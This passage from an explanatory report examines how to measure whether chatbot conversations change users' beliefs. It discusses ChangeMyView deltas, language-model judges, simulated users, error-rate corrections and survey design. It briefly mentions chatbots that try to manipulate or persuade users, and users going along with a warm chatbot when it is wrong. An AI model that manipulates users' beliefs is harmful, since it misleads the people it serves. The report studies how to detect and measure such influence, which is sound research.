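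The timing of a user's agreement may also matter. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people rated their belief after every message from a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Of the 84 people whose ratings the researchers grouped by pattern, 44 barely changed their belief. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early on, then partly changed back. A "good point" after the chatbot's second message could therefore accurately reflect a user's belief at that moment but overstate how much it has changed by the end of the conversation.

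### Detecting manipulation is a different task

A company might instead look for manipulative language from the chatbot and assume that users' beliefs changed where it appears. Shen and colleagues tested this assumption on their conversations, using four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. The methods produced nine scores for qualities such as truthfulness, fairness and the use of manipulative tactics.

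Only one of the nine scores, an overall rating of the conversation's persuasiveness, had a statistically significant correlation with the size of the belief change. That correlation was 0.14, so the rating accounts for about 2% of the variation. The other eight correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04.

As Shen and colleagues point out, these methods may still work well for their intended purpose. A chatbot can try to manipulate someone without changing their mind, or change it with plain facts. A company should care about manipulation whether or not it succeeds, but a manipulation score doesn't identify which users were persuaded.

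### Deltas on ChangeMyView

Researchers who want many examples of declared belief change often use ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Under the community's rules, as described in *Winning Arguments* (Tan and colleagues, 2016), a poster whose view has changed, even partly, replies to the successful comment with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains how and why. A program confirms each delta and keeps a public leaderboard of the people who have earned the most. According to The Next Web (2019), the rules ask any reader whose view has changed to award a delta, although researchers usually count only those from the original poster.

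A delta is better evidence of belief change than "good point" because it explicitly refers to a change of view and requires an explanation. People also seem to award deltas sparingly. *The language of opinion change on social media* (Monti et al., 2022) examined social and political discussions in which 38,165 of about 3.7 million comments, or roughly 1%, earned a delta. The posters answered another 504,550 comments without awarding one, so only about 7% of the comments they answered earned a delta. That share would probably be much higher if posters gave deltas just to be polite.

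Posters still award deltas in public, where other members are watching and the person who made the argument is waiting for a reply and stands to gain a point on the leaderboard. Posters have also agreed in advance that they may be wrong, so they can look open-minded if they award a delta and stubborn if they refuse every argument. Nobody asks them to rate their belief privately before and after the discussion.

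Deltas also cover changes of very different sizes. Freeborn and colleagues (2026), in *Change My View?*, distinguish posters who abandon their view, those who qualify it, and those who acknowledge good points without fully changing their minds. They think deltas almost certainly miss smaller shifts. Posters who dislike the format or change their minds a week later may never award one.

In *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues (2023) tested whether people who awarded deltas behaved differently afterwards. They compared about 13,900 people who had awarded one with about 15,000 who had posted an opinion without doing so, and recorded which of 51 social and political communities each person joined or left within a year. People who had awarded a delta were no more likely to join or leave communities overall, but they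 were significantly more likely to do so in seven mostly satirical communities. For example, their odds of leaving a pro-Trump forum were roughly 20% higher.

Movement between communities is weak evidence about whether the deltas were sincere. A person can change their mind about one tax without leaving a politics forum, and people often read forums they disagree with. The comparison was also observational, so whatever made people willing to award deltas may also have made them more likely to move between certain communities.

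### Predicting a delta from the argument

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested whether language models could tell which arguments had earned a delta. They matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts and asked eight models to judge each reply separately. The models saw the original post and the challenger's reply but not the poster's response, so they had to predict whether the reply had persuaded the poster.

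The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time when judging whether a reply had earned a delta, which a poster awards for being persuaded. Half of the replies had earned one, so random guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. The models scored between 0.08 and 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the labels, because a poster can be persuaded by a reply but award the delta later in the discussion.

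The kind of error depended heavily on how the researchers worded the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged that about 80% of the replies had changed the original poster's view when it played the poster, but about 20% when it predicted the reaction as an outside observer. The true figure was 50% both times. All eight models judged fewer replies persuasive as observers than as the poster. A company using such a model to estimate how often its chatbot persuades people could get an answer four times as high by rewording the prompt.

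*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports a much better result. A language model scored human debates from ChangeMyView, and its scores separated replies that had earned a delta from those that had not with high accuracy. One likely reason is that the model could read the poster's reaction. The researchers did not calculate the same score for a set of counselling exchanges because those lacked the patients' reactions. If so, a model can recognise a declaration of changed belief, which is much easier than predicting one from the argument. Neither study tested whether the people who declared a change had really changed their beliefs.

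### Why simulated users cannot fill the gap

Collecting belief ratings from people is slow, so researchers sometimes have a language model play the user and give a rating after every message, at almost no cost. But these ratings are just more text from the model, and they show what a person would believe only if the model reacts as people do.

Huang tested simulated users on the same WildChat conversations used to study how real users respond to a challenge. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while a simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each. The simulator disputed whatever it judged incorrect, sometimes including the opinion it was supposed to hold. It also acknowledged the chatbot's message after 15.9% of challenges, compared with 2.1% for real users. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to the real difference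 between challenges and endorsements, but they pushed back much more often than people do.

Simulated users can also be persuaded by messages that contain no argument. Moore and colleagues compared several current language models as persuaders with a program that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". Two ordinary simulators moved further in response to the program than to GPT-5's arguments. Of six persuaders, the program ranked first with one of these simulators and second with the other. It ranked last with a simulator that explicitly tracked a set of related beliefs, so which persuader looked best depended largely on the simulator. Researchers can find out which simulator is right only by collecting ratings from people.

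### How errors change a measured rate

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a text-based measure that sorts conversations into "changed" and "not changed". Sensitivity is the share of users whose belief changed that the measure correctly flags. Specificity is the share of users whose belief did not change that it correctly leaves unflagged. The likelihood ratio introduced earlier is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity. As Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the rate that such a measure reports depends on both:

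observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If 30% of users change their belief, a measure with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity correctly flags 18% of all users (0.6 × 30%) and wrongly flags another 7% (0.1 × 70%). The observed rate of 25% is fairly close to the true 30% because the missed changes and false alarms partly cancel out. About 72% of the flagged users had changed their belief.

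The same measure would be useless for a rare belief. If only one user in 10,000 changed, it would flag about 10% of users, almost all of them wrongly. Even with a specificity of 99.95%, or one false alarm per 2,000 unchanged users, it would flag about 0.056% of users, and roughly nine in ten of those would not have changed.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that 0.048% of conversations showed a user adopting or deepening a false belief, a rate so low that false alarms alone could produce it. This would happen if their whole procedure wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000, or roughly one in ten of those that reached its final step. The estimate may still be accurate, but testing the procedure on a few dozen or even a few hundred conversations cannot establish that. To be 95% confident that false alarms are rarer than one in 2,000, researchers would have to check about 6,000 conversations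 in which no belief had changed and find no false alarms.

Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, warns that a near-zero rate from a measure with low sensitivity provides almost no information about the true rate.

Researchers who know the sensitivity and specificity can work backwards to the true rate, using a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

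true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the common case above, this gives (0.25 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.6 + 0.9 − 1), or 30%, which matches the true rate. The correction becomes unstable when the measure is poor. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the original poster, its sensitivity was about 84% and its specificity about 25%, so the denominator is only 0.09. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate would change the corrected rate by about 11 points.

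### When errors differ between chatbots

A measure that has the same error rates with every chatbot can still rank them correctly. Suppose one chatbot changes the beliefs of 20% of its users and another changes the beliefs of 30%. With the sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 90% used above, the observed rates would be 20% and 25%. The measure halves the difference but still ranks the more persuasive chatbot higher.

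The ranking can fail if unpersuaded users agree more often with one chatbot than with another, as in the earlier example of a friendlier chatbot. Suppose that a plain chatbot and a warm one each change the beliefs of 20% of their users, and that the measure has a sensitivity of 60% for both. Among users who haven't changed their minds, 10% thank or agree with the plain chatbot, compared with 20% for the warm one. The observed rates are then 20% and 28%. These figures are invented, but Yazan and colleagues did find that people more often went along with a warm chatbot when it was wrong.

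Collecting more transcripts does not help, because it only makes the misleading difference look more certain. Correcting the rates can even make it larger:

| | Plain chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of belief change | 20% | 20% |
| Observed rate | 20% | 28% |
| Corrected with the plain chatbot's error rates | 20% | 36% |
| Corrected with each chatbot's own error rates | 20% | 20% |

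Fiedler found this problem in real data. Language-model judges graded two other models' answers to biology questions with known correct answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's uncorrected grades made it look 12.7 points less accurate because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models widened the false gap to 33 points. The confidence intervals excluded zero both times, so a researcher could have confidently concluded that Qwen was more accurate.

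Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and reporting how much they differ. This means collecting belief ratings from each chatbot's users, and probably collecting them again after an update that changes the chatbot's tone. Even separate corrections did not fully solve the problem in the biology example. The best ones correctly showed Gemma ahead but put its advantage at about 14 or 15 points.

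### Checking a measure against ratings

A company could check a text-based measure of belief change by asking a random sample of users what they believe. Users who are already answering a survey, or who wrote an unusually clear "you've convinced me", would not be representative. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes a similar point about labelling harmful posts. If a model makes more mistakes on some kinds of content than on others, error rates from a convenience sample will not apply to the rest.

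When a selected user states an opinion, a language model could restate it as a single sentence, as in Costello and colleagues' experiments, and the user could rate that sentence before the chatbot replies. They would rate it again on a separate page soon after the conversation, and once more some weeks later. Shen and colleagues did not collect a later rating, so their models predicted only what people reported immediately after the conversation.

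The company would also need a control group, because some ratings will change by chance. It could ask volunteers to rate several of their beliefs and then have the chatbot discuss one, chosen at random. The mother might rate her beliefs about sugar, cold weather and reading in dim light, but talk only about sugar. Her other two ratings would show how much her answers drift when she hasn't discussed the belief with the chatbot. They would also make it less obvious which answer interests the researchers.

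The company should decide in advance how large a change in a rating counts. If it chooses 20 points, and 26% of ratings of discussed beliefs fall by at least that much, compared with 6% of ratings of undiscussed beliefs, the conversations account for about 20 of the 26 percentage points. This comparison cannot show which people changed because of the conversation, since a rating that fell by 25 points might have fallen without it.

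The text-based measure would then label every conversation, including those of the people who gave ratings. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines the two. In its simplest form, it estimates the measure's average error in the rated sample and removes that error from the result for all conversations:

corrected rate = flagged rate in all conversations + (rate of change by ratings − flagged rate in the rated sample)

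Suppose the measure flags 28% of 100,000 conversations. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 29%, while the ratings indicate belief change in 20%. The corrected rate is 28 + (20 − 29), or 19%. The method works even when the measure is inaccurate, because the ratings correct for its average error.

An inaccurate text-based measure adds little precision, however. GPT-4o's estimates correlated with actual change at 0.46. At that correlation, combining 1,000 ratings with a huge number of transcripts gives about the same precision as 1,270 ratings alone. The gain from ordinary logs would probably be smaller, since GPT-4o also had each person's first rating, which those logs do not contain. A company that wants only an overall average may find it simpler to ask a few hundred more people than to build a text-based measure.

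Transcripts are more useful for deciding whom to ask. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) describes design-based supervised learning, which allows researchers to check some conversations more often than others, as long as they know each one's chance of selection. For each conversation, they calculate:

corrected label = machine label + (true label − machine label) ÷ chance of selection

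Researchers keep the machine label for conversations they did not select for checking. If they selected one conversation in 100, they count each error they find 100 times to represent the similar conversations they didn't check. They can then use the corrected labels to estimate an average or to study whether belief changes more in longer conversations. For a rare outcome, a company could survey half of the users whose conversations the measure flagged and one in 1,000 of the rest, because a simple random sample of 1,000 would probably include no cases if the true rate were one in 2,000. However, the company would have to collect first ratings from everyone who might later be selected, before their conversations, because the measure can flag a conversation only after it has taken place.

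Both corrections produce accurate averages, but neither makes the label on a single transcript a reliable judgement about that person. Both also depend on the ratings being accurate, so if users lower their ratings to please the company, the corrected figure will include that error.

### The costs of asking

Paying participants is a fairly small part of what such a study requires. Shen and colleagues paid $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, or roughly $4 per session. But the error rates, like other results from paid participants, may not apply to a company's own logs.

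Ordinary users can ignore the request. Suppose that 1,000 people receive it, 300 answer, and the ratings of 20% of those 300 have changed. The rate among all 1,000 would be 6% if nobody who ignored the request had changed, and 76% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the company cannot rule them out from the answers alone. It can give more weight to answers from people whose transcripts resemble those of people who did not answer, but this removes the bias only if the transcripts reflect whatever made people ignore the request. For example, the transcript of a user who felt misled and left without saying so might look just like that of a satisfied user.

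Privacy is another obstacle. The company has to link what someone typed, perhaps about an illness or a marriage, to a statement of what they believe, and keep that link for weeks. Sharma and colleagues limited their analysis to single transcripts for privacy reasons. The company could ask users for permission, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and they may write more carefully once they know researchers will read the conversation. The company could reduce the privacy risk by having its software label the transcript, then storing only the label and the ratings.

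Asking users to rate a belief before a conversation can also change their answers. A user who has just rated a belief at 80 may notice for the first time that they hold an opinion, defend it harder, or give a similar number later to seem consistent. Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions may encourage people to keep their answers stable. They also note that people are inaccurate when asked directly how much they have changed, and that asking what they would otherwise have thought reduces this bias. A company could therefore skip the first rating for a random half of the sample. It could then ask the mother, after the conversation, how confident she would have been about sugar if the conversation had never happened. A further group of users should get no questions until the conversation is over. If these users write "you're right" at a different rate from those who gave a rating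 beforehand, the first question has changed the words the company is trying to interpret.
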